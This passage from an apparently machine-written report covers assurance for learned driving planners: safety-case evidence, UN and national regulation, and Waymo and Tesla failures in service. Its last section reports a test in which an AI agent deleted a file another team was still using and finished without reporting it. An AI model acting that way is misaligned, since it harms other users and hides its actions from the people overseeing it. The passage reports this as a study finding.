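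| The training signal does not favour forbidden passes | An audit of the reward, simulator and recorded driving | Simulated oncoming drivers always brake, so risky passes score well |
| The planner waits in tests when the specification requires it | Fresh scenarios that vary gap, delay and visibility | The planner accepts shorter gaps after long waits |
| The runtime check stops any forbidden pass that the planner still proposes | The check's miss rate on the planner's own dangerous errors | The planner and the check miss the same road users |
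| Monitoring reveals a false claim in time to restrict the fleet | Records of short-gap encounters, with a limit that triggers action | The monitor misses the road users that the planner missed |

Suppose the developer limits the acceptable risk of a collision to one in a million per pass and writes a rule that the planner must wait if the gap is under six seconds. In the earlier example, simulations put the risk at one in 10,000 for a 4.9-second gap and one in a million for a seven-second gap. If the risk falls by a constant factor with each additional second of gap, it is about one in 110,000 at six seconds, or nine times the limit. The developer must either raise the minimum gap to seven seconds or justify a higher limit. An assessor should reject the specification if the developer chose the higher limit only because the planner already met it.

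For the training signal, the developer can use the reward audit described earlier, which NAVSIM's PDMS would fail. Even with a better formula, the developer should score risky passes in which the oncoming driver brakes late or not at all. An assessor should reject this sub-claim if the developer submits only the formula.

A safety case can still succeed if its sub-claim about the training signal fails, because a planner can drive much better than its reward requires. The developer could withdraw the sub-claim and rely more on testing. But the assessor should then demand more tests, since the training would give little reason to expect good choices in situations between the tested ones.

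The planner from the earlier gap-and-delay table would not meet the testing sub-claim. With a six-second gap and a minute's delay, it went in 18 runs out of 20, although the revised rule requires it to wait. The developer would have to retrain it and retest it on scenarios the engineers had not used for tuning. Counterfactual tests would help show that the planner waits because of the oncoming car.

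The number of new tests needed depends on how dangerous a mistake would be. At a 4.9-second gap, a forbidden pass has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision. If the planner makes that pass in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, the risk per encounter is below 1 in 10 million, and 3,000 runs without a failure would support this. At a two-second gap, where a pass might have a 1 in 10 chance of a collision, the same failure rate would give a risk of 1 in 10,000. To bring that risk below 1 in 1 million, the failure rate would have to be under 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 runs without a failure to support. An assessor should reject a single average over all gaps, because it could hide failures at the shortest ones.

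A runtime check could reduce the number of tests needed, but only if it catches the planner's mistakes. If it misses half the road users that the planner misses, as in the earlier example, the developer can claim only that it halves the risk from those mistakes. An assessor should reject any calculation that multiplies the two failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent. The developer must also show that the check acts before the car crosses the centre line.

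Monitoring doesn't make the planner safer unless someone acts on the results. Suppose the developer claims in the safety case that the planner will make a forbidden pass in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with short gaps, and the fleet records 50,000 such encounters a month. The developer should then expect fewer than 50 forbidden passes a month. If there are 80, the claim is almost certainly false, even if nobody has crashed. The developer should use the whole recording to count forbidden passes, because an oncoming motorcycle that the planner missed may come into view a few seconds later. People should also review a sample of the recordings. An assessor should reject a monitoring plan unless it sets a limit in advance and specifies what the developer will do if the fleet exceeds it.

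The safety case requires a correct specification, because good test results against the wrong rule are little evidence of safety. If the planner fails its tests, a runtime check can support the safety case only to the extent that the developer has measured how well the check catches those failures.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. As Favarò and colleagues described her objection in 2023, developers tend to build the case afterwards and include only favourable evidence. GSN can make this worse, because its tree presents each claim separately and leads the reader towards the conclusion at the top. An engineer who has to support the claim that the planner waits at short gaps will naturally look for tests in which it waited, and the 18 runs in which it went may end up in a bug report instead of the safety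 case.

Waymo tries to counter this with the form of its safety case. Favarò and colleagues use tables instead of a tree, with one column for the limits of each argument and another for counter-arguments. Safety experts who did not develop the testing methods write the case, the methods' owners check it for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias. These checks should catch many honest mistakes, but everyone involved works within the company. The counter-argument column also records why Waymo rejected each alternative, so it could become a list of objections the company has already answered, which is less useful to an assessor than the objections that remain open.

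Outside review helps with the first problem. PlusAI's framework includes a claim that its case is independently audited. Aurora hired the safety company Edge Case in early 2026 to evaluate the structure and claims of its case, according to Business Wire. Such an audit can find that the case lacks a claim about the planner's trade-off. To check whether such a claim is true, an auditor would also need the test results, including failures, and ideally the ability to choose new tests.

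Another remedy is to record explicit defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false, but a place for them in the diagram is not enough. Assurance 2.0 encourages developers to look for defeaters, yet the three worked tables in Chen and colleagues' paper contain none. The paper also lists the practical handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among the method's remaining problems. A developer could give a separate team the job of finding defeaters and judge that team by how many real problems it finds.

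The strongest reply to Leveson is to attach a measurement to each important claim and state in advance what result would show that the claim is false. UL 4600 calls these measurements safety performance indicators, and Aurora includes them in its framework. The limit of 50 forbidden passes a month is an example. Bias can still enter if a company can move the limit after seeing the data. According to Favarò and colleagues' 2025 paper, Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation. This is good practice, but outsiders need to see the targets to confirm that Waymo kept to them.

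## How regulators judge the case

A safety case is the developer's own argument, so someone outside the company has to decide whether it is good enough. In June 2026, governments agreed on the first common method for judging safety cases. The method relies heavily on the manufacturer's argument and very little on fixed tests, so much depends on how well an authority can challenge what the manufacturer submits.

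### The UN rules and their legal status

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, adopted the rules on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with a shared technical foundation, because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that such regulations bind the countries that apply them, and that those countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose to write into national law.

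Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will be adopted and take effect the same day unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It would not bind countries that object or give notice that they will not apply it from that date. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted entry into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

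According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks UN vehicle regulations, an international workshop on implementing the rules first met on 15 October. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting the accompanying guidance, after a discussion at WP.29 in November 2026. Regulation 185 could therefore apply for about two months before governments formally agree how to interpret it.

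### What the manufacturer submits

In March, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes most of the elements in the first two columns below. The third column applies them to the delivery van.

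| The manufacturer provides | The authority can check | What this could reveal about the van |
|---|---|---|
| A safety management system covering design, production and use | Audits and company procedures | Who may change the collision penalty, and who reviews the change |
| A safety case | The claims, arguments and evidence | Whether the case states when the car must wait and when it should go |
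| Simulators and other test environments | Whether their results are credible | Whether simulated oncoming drivers always brake |
| Track and road tests | Results, demonstrations and extra tests | Whether the car waits at gaps that the authority chooses |
| Monitoring, reports and recorded data | Serious events and longer trends | Whether the car accepts shorter gaps in service than it did in tests |

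When the authority reviews the management system, it mostly assesses the company. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance has the authority check that the safety policy covers principles, known risks, organisational structure, evidence of commitment and ways of engaging staff. A company with a poor system is unlikely to control a learned planner well, but a good system provides little direct evidence about when the planner pulls out.

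Monitoring is closer to the planner's choices. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the draft: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events and periodic reports on trends. Because crashes are rare, the European Commission has also studied the warning signs that precede them. Its researchers used recordings of everyday driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883. This means that headway would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

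That is a useful result, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, a threshold that flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal stretches would flag about 25,000 normal stretches for each crash it caught. Headway also measures only the gap to the vehicle in front, so it would miss a car that pulls out round the van towards an oncoming cyclist. Authorities would need a separate indicator for the gap to oncoming traffic.

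### What the rules require of the car's behaviour

Sidley quotes several behaviour requirements from the early-2026 draft of the global regulation. The most important for the trade-off is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this has the same problem as the top rule in a strict priority order, because every pass carries some risk. The requirement that the system be free from *unreasonable* risk allows for some risk, but the draft sets no numerical limit. The manufacturer has to propose a tolerable level of risk and defend it.

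For critical situations, the draft adds that "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity". The two requirements can conflict. In nuTonomy's test, where two vehicles suddenly appear ahead, swerving into the opposite lane would reduce the impact speed but could make the automated car the cause of the collision. Neither sentence gives either requirement priority, so a manufacturer would have to explain its choice in the safety case.

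The rules also cover excess caution by prohibiting unreasonable disruption of traffic. Britain proposed clearer guidance on this in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a car would not break the rule by joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn across traffic, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. At the van, this suggests that waiting for a safe gap is acceptable, but blocking a queue for ten minutes when safe gaps keep appearing probably is not. Because the provision protects other traffic, it gives an authority little reason to object if a car on an empty street wastes only its passenger's time.

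Regulators have not fully settled whose safety counts. At a UN meeting in May 2026, the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The experts noted that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, and some asked whether the change would oblige cars to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the proposal further.

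The rules also do not always specify how to check what they require. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) had made a similar complaint about draft EU rules, which required cars to anticipate hazards but did not explicitly include anticipation in the assessment. For a learned planner, anticipation includes slowing before a cyclist emerges from behind the van, so an authority that tests only emergency braking would miss an important part of the trade-off.

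### National and regional approaches

**European Union.** An authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: within a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs, and in automated valet parking. As adopted in 2022, it defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar services and situations. The definition does not mention a competent and careful driver, so it leaves more room for argument about which human drivers to use for the comparison. An amendment in force since 24 March 2026 removed the limit on the number of vehicles for valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system.

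**United Kingdom.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates technical approval of the vehicle from authorisation to drive itself. A named company must put the vehicle forward and take responsibility for how it drives. That company can be the software developer instead of the carmaker, in which case the regulator would deal directly with the people who trained the planner. The Act follows a joint report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission. The report considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no at-fault accident, and something safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low. In 2026 the government consulted on its draft safety principles, described earlier.

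In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal standard covers how an automated driving system drives. Sidley notes that US law requires these standards to be specific and objective, which is easier to achieve for a braking distance than for a trade-off. The regulator, NHTSA, can investigate defects and seek a recall once vehicles are on the road, so it usually examines whether a risk was unreasonable only after something has gone wrong. NHTSA told Congress that its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, has called for a more proactive approach.

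American support for the global regulation does not change this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a domestic process and to give written notice if it cannot incorporate the text. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the regulation into law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, driving competencies and remote assistance, and is taking comments until July 2027.

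California requires its own permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment, so a company needs permission before each stage. The permits also carry the reporting duties described earlier. A bill introduced in the US House in February 2026 would replace state rules with a federal framework. Consumer Reports wants states to keep their powers. Federal rules don't require approval before deployment, so California's permits fill an obvious gap.

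China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the global draft with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). More detail could make compliance easier to check, but it would help with the trade-off only if the tests include decisions about when to wait as well as emergencies.

Supervised systems come under different rules. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver control assistance, states that drivers always remain responsible for the vehicle (EUR-Lex). Approval under this regulation is weak support for driverless use of the same planner, because a supervising driver may have been correcting the planner's mistakes.

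### Whether the rules test the planner's objective

None of these rules tests a planner's objective separately from its behaviour. The EU regulation comes closest, because it requires the manufacturer to outline the software architecture and explain how it determined that the system's logic was implemented. The manufacturer must also supply its acceptance criteria and the normal, critical and failure scenarios it chose. The explanation could include the cost function of a hand-written planner, or the training data and reward of an end-to-end planner, but the training data and reward would not establish what the network learned.

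Testing behaviour is still the right approach in principle, because the learned objective is only a description of the planner's choices across situations, but it is difficult to cover enough situations. The EU regulation lists gap acceptance and overtaking among the driving tasks, so an authority has good grounds to ask about the van. Suppose the authority runs 30 track tests on a planner that makes a forbidden pass in 5% of encounters after a long wait and never otherwise. The planner has about a 21% chance of passing every test if all 30 include a long wait, and about an 86% chance if only three do. An assessor who did not think to vary the wait would probably approve it.

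There is a good argument for technology-neutral rules, which set the same safety requirements for every design. A rule that required object lists, for example, would favour hybrid designs even if a single network drove more safely, and it could quickly become outdated. AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. The next phase of UN work has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, and its terms of reference require them to be technology-neutral.

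Japan has nevertheless asked the UN group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan's October 2026 paper describes these systems as using one AI model for the whole driving task. It raises concerns that their decisions are opaque, that their results may not be reproducible, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Those concerns are reasonable, but the definition is too narrow for the trade-off, because it might include Tesla and exclude Waymo even though both use a trained network to propose the path.

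A better approach would be to require the same level of safety from every planner but vary the evidence required according to how the planner makes its choices. A developer whose planner learned when to go could have to provide a reward audit, tests that vary gap and delay, and counterfactual tests, while a developer with a hand-written planner could submit its formula and fewer tests.

A related dispute is whether every retrained network needs a new approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a paper submitted to WP.29 treats a retrained network as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities instead check how a manufacturer manages data, training, testing and changes, so that they would not have to re-approve each model update. Full re-approval might be impractical for a company that retrains every two months, but a well-run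 process can still produce a planner that takes more risks after long waits. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat a fixed set of trade-off tests for every update and add some new scenarios each time.

### Whether authorities can challenge the argument

Under the UN rules, the manufacturer chooses how to represent a careful driver, which scenarios to run and what level of risk to defend as acceptable. It also owns the simulator and most of the data. An assessor who receives only the finished safety case can check that the argument is consistent, but may be unable to tell which unfavourable results the manufacturer left out.

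Consumer Reports warns that without meaningful independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It suggests that the regulator direct its own evaluation or require independent experts to verify the system. It also wants crash reports to include the miles driven and any use of remote assistance. Its concern is about American law, where no authority has to approve the case first. The concern applies less strongly in Europe, where an authority must review the case, but a review by people who cannot scrutinize the simulator would add little.

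Under mutual recognition, if one country approves a planner after a superficial review, other countries that apply Regulation 185 would generally have to accept the approval. ETSC argues that an audit is not enough to check whether a car complies with another country's traffic rules, and that someone should test the car on that country's roads. The new implementation workshop should help authorities share methods and interpretations, but it cannot provide engineers to authorities that lack them.

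Approval is harder when a carmaker applies with a planner that another company trained. In a paper, Britain and its vehicle approval agency have suggested that authorities could approve an ADS as a separate unit, which would let them audit the supplier once instead of once for every vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the paper also lists drawbacks, including withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. Separate approval would be useful if it gave the authority access to the training and test records, but it could make matters worse if the carmaker treated the certificate as a reason not to examine how the planner behaves in its own vehicle.

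An authority can mount a serious challenge without matching the manufacturer's resources. It could choose 30 encounters with the van, with different gaps and delays, ask the manufacturer to predict from its simulator what the car will do in each, and then run the same encounters on a track with soft targets. Thirty correct predictions would be only modest evidence that the planner is safe. But if the simulator predicted that the car would wait every time and the car pulled out in four of the tests, the authority would have good reason to reject the thousands of simulated runs behind the claim until the manufacturer explained the difference.

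## Failures found in service

Even a demanding authority can test only a sample of the situations a planner will meet, so some failures appear only after the cars enter service. Since 2025, Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and drivers have reported Teslas running red lights while driving themselves under supervision. The right repair depends on whether the fault lay in perception, knowledge of the rules, human advice or the trade-off between progress and safety. The cause is publicly known in only some of these cases.

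### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar earlier incidents were likely.

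Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents by late November. The Robot Report describes one in which a car passed a school bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, the company released a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

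This is one of the clearest published examples of a wrong priority. The cars had detected the buses and were stopping for them, so perception and rule knowledge had worked at least that far. A bad prediction triggered the fault, but it would have done little harm if staying stopped had ranked above getting out of the way, and Waymo's fix changed that ranking. The feature was meant to keep the car from obstructing other people, which normally corrects excess caution, but here it made the car less cautious than it should have been.

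Waymo could have looked for this fault before the release by replaying recorded bus stops with the old and new prediction software and counting how often the car set off early. The replays would need to vary how long the bus stays and whether another vehicle is waiting behind the car, since both could affect the estimate that the car is in the way. A test that counted only collisions would probably have missed the fault, because none of the incidents Waymo linked to it ended in a collision. Waymo has not said in the recall report whether it compared the two versions in replay.

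### The first fix and the violations after it

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, after the rate of these events rose. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

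Some evidence already suggested that the explanation might be incomplete. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while schools in Austin and Atlanta had recorded a total of 25 violations. Some violations may never have led to a citation, but others may have had a different cause. The Austin district also said that five of its 19 incidents happened after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. However, Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five incidents may not have had it.

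Education Week (2026) reported that the violations continued after the December recall. The Austin total had reached 23 by January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the completed recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete.

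The fix may still have had some effect, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks. If there were 20 violations in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 27 school weeks, for example, three-fifths would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had halved. But Waymo had told NHTSA that the remedy addressed the issue, and halving the rate would fall well short of that. NHTSA's query will examine what caused the later incidents, and nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the old priority still applied in some situations or other faults produced the same behaviour.

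Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation. The number of active school buses the cars met and the number they passed would be much better evidence.

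### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

At least one later violation had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistance agent. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an unoccupied Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The bus was loading students on the other side of an undivided road, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan replied "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The weather was clear and there was no crash.

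The human advice was wrong, and November's change to the car's priorities could not have corrected it. But the design also let a single mistaken answer override a correct stop. Waymo says its driving system can reject advice, so either the system lacked good evidence that the lights were flashing or it gave the answer more weight than that evidence. The NTSB's preliminary account does not establish which of these happened, why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, or whether the car would have stayed put without a reply. The board has not yet published a probable cause.

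A safer design would require confirmation of a "No", because a mistaken "No" sends the car past children, while a mistaken "Yes" only makes the passenger wait briefly. Suppose cars send this prompt 10,000 times a year when the signals are active, and assistants wrongly answer "No" 1% of the time, resulting in 100 illegal passes. Requiring a second assistant to agree would reduce that to one if their mistakes were independent, but two people looking at the same poor video will often make the same mistake. The design could also require the car's own sensors to confirm that the lights are off.

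Waymo could have measured the assistants' error rate beforehand by sending them recorded scenes with known answers. NHTSA had identified remote assistance as a possible weak point 40 days before the event. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, asked what criteria the car or a remote assistant used to decide that the car could proceed despite a stopped bus.

Five vehicles besides the Waymo passed the bus that morning. While considering the recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. Those rates help estimate the added risk, but they are a poor standard for acceptable behaviour because a competent and careful driver stays stopped.

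### Waymo on freeways

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times between April and November 2026. The first three rows below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The last two come from the November recall documents, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date | Entries | What happened |
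|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered lanes that cones marked as closed |

Fifteen of the 24 entries are from three days. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat each other's mistakes, so a fleet needs a way to close a stretch of road to every car as soon as one fails there.

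Waymo attributes the Phoenix entries to a failure to recognise closure signs, which could be a fault in perception or rule knowledge. For the May entries, it told NHTSA that the system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the car recognised the closed lane and entered it anyway to avoid something else, the priority was wrong, but if it misidentified the closed lane as open, moving away from a hazard may have been a sensible choice given that error.

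Engineers could tell the two causes apart by replaying the May scenes with the lane closure given to the planner as an explicit input. If the car still enters the lane, the priority is at fault. They could then remove the other hazard to see whether it caused the car to drive between the cones. If Waymo had run the same tests before launch, with different cone spacings and hazards of different severity, it might have found the fault without workers nearby.

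The June fix addressed both possible causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo started installing the fix on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Addressing both causes at once was sensible for safety, but it left outsiders unable to tell which fault returned in the autumn.

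The dates of the November entries also affect the diagnosis. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three more cars entered coned-off lanes within days of that change. California's DMV described three cars entering a closure on Route 101, which the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates to 5 November. These may be two events or one event with conflicting dates. An entry on the 5th would count against only the June fix, but one on the 9th would count against the November change too.

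A different failure on Interstate 280 attracted more attention. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that police do this to clear debris or protect a crash scene ahead. A Waymo tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

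The planner may have lacked the rule and treated the patrol cars as slow traffic, or it may have recognised them and given too much weight to getting past. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has publicly said which. A counterfactual test could replace the patrol cars with ordinary cars moving the same way. If the planner attempts to pass in both versions, the police lights probably don't affect its decision.

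### The freeway ban and the November recalls

On 11 November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the company's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, which posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present. The restriction will stay until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

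Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. It said it did so to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

On 20 November, the company announced two recalls it had filed the day before. Rivers reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The software remedy for the closed-lane recall was unfinished as of 30 November, so Waymo kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other recall concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished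 the software update for this recall on 6 November. The fault looks like one of perception or memory, since an officer's instruction to stop still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer.

Waymo's favourable crash record is consistent with these failures. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn's closed-lane events, so they would not appear in its crash rates. The main comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways. A fleet can therefore have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets and still be unfit to drive past road workers at speed. If the 11 entries into closed lanes were independent, the absence of collisions would rule out only a collision risk above about 24% per entry. California was right to act on the entries without waiting for a crash.

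### Tesla's supervised system

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.88 million Teslas with FSD, the company's supervised driving system. In its opening notice, the agency counted 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Reported violations included entering a junction on a red light, crossing into an oncoming lane, and trying to turn the wrong way into a road. NHTSA opened the case as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and did not conclude in the notice that FSD was defective.

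These reports are harder to interpret than Waymo's because, like Tesla's crash figures, they reflect the supervising driver as well as the planner. If the driver brakes in time, the violation may never be reported to NHTSA.

Some complaints alleged that the car failed to detect or display the correct signal, which suggests a perception fault. Several incidents happened at one junction in Maryland, where Tesla then made a change. Repeated failures in one place suggest that the car misread something about that junction, such as the position of its lights, more than they suggest a general tendency to run red lights. A car that displayed a red light and drove on would be more worrying, but even that would not prove a bad trade-off, because the display is an auxiliary output and the steering may not depend on it.

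Tesla could test for the difference by taking recorded approaches to junctions and changing only the colour of the light. It could then add a queue behind the car or a long wait. If the planner stops reliably without these additions but sets off early with them, the trade-off is the likely cause.

FSD also lets drivers adjust the trade-off by choosing a speed profile. In late 2025, the profiles ranged from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which Tesla described as driving faster and changing lanes more often than the next profile down, "Hurry". Drivers can reasonably choose gentle acceleration or a longer wait for a gap. But when the faster profiles also accept more risk, they impose it on people who didn't choose the setting, such as an oncoming cyclist.

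A developer could check this with the earlier van test. Suppose the gentle profile goes round the van when the gap is seven seconds and the fast one when it is six. With the collision risks used before, the fast profile accepts about nine times as much risk at its switching point as the gentle one. The safety case therefore needs a limit that applies to every profile, and the developer has to run the gap-and-delay tests on each one, because a result for the default profile would not cover the others.

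Incident data should also record which profile was active. If a fast profile accounted for 20% of miles and 50% of violations, its violation rate would be four times that of the other profiles combined. Drivers who choose it may supervise less closely or use busier roads, so the developer would still need the controlled tests to measure how much of the difference comes from the planner. NHTSA's opening counts did not separate the profiles.

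### What to do after a failure

Waymo's school bus cases show that a developer can repair one fault and still leave the public exposed to the same behaviour. The following procedure would reduce that risk. It is for use after the developer has restricted the cars wherever another failure could seriously hurt someone.

1. Name the broken claim in terms of behaviour. "The car doesn't give priority to avoiding obstruction over staying stopped" describes one cause. "The car stays stopped until the school bus signals end" also covers the remote assistant's mistake.
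2. Search the whole fleet's recordings for the same pattern, including cases with no crash, complaint or citation. The search should extend to similar situations. In the school bus cases and the hand-signal case, the cars stopped or obeyed at first and then stopped complying too early. A search for any car that sets off before a legal instruction to stop has ended would cover both.
3. Count the encounters as well as the failures. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, because a rate is impossible to calculate without that number.
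4. Find the cause by replaying each failure and changing one thing at a time, such as the predictions, the list of detected objects or the remote assistant's answer. NHTSA also requested the cars' planned paths and their predictions of other road users' movements, which an outside investigator would need to check the diagnosis.
5. Test the fix in scenes where the car should wait and in scenes where it should go.
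6. Reopen the safety case. Withdraw the false claim, find out why the evidence for it was misleading, and check every other claim that relies on the same evidence.

The fifth step is easy to do badly. The table shows the number of runs out of 1,000 in which the car moved, for two fixes to the school bus fault. The results are invented.

| Scene | Correct choice | Old software | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
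| Bus with active signals, nobody behind | Wait | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus with active signals, another car behind | Wait | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Parked bus with its signals off | Go round when clear | 985 | 980 | 410 |
| Fire engine behind, no bus | Move aside | 995 | 640 | 990 |

Both fixes pass every test in which the car should wait. Fix A removes the feature that clears a path for priority vehicles, so the car now often blocks fire engines. Fix B makes the car treat almost every bus as if its signals were active. A developer who replayed only the original failures would have accepted either fix. The specification also needs to define what the car should do when a fire engine comes up behind it while it is waiting at a school bus, because the two priorities then conflict.

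The developer should then decide how much driving will confirm the fix. To show that the car passes fewer than 1 in 5,000 active school buses, the developer needs about 15,000 encounters without a violation. A fleet that meets 1,000 such buses each school day would take three weeks to reach that number. If a car passes one during that time, the developer cannot yet call the problem fixed and should keep the fleet away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin district had requested in November 2025.

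## What driving assurance suggests for other goal-directed AI

AI agents that carry out long tasks on computers must trade off finishing the task against staying within limits, much as the planner at the delivery van trades off progress against safety. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the safety company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. The agent could have asked first and accepted a delay, but it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

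Similar arithmetic applies to an agent that deletes a file rather than spend 30 minutes asking whether another team needs it. If there is a 10% chance that the team does, the agent is acting as if the team's loss were worth less than 300 minutes. Few people would endorse the deletion if the file takes two days to rebuild. But the agent may instead have estimated that chance as close to zero, just as a planner may misjudge a gap in traffic.

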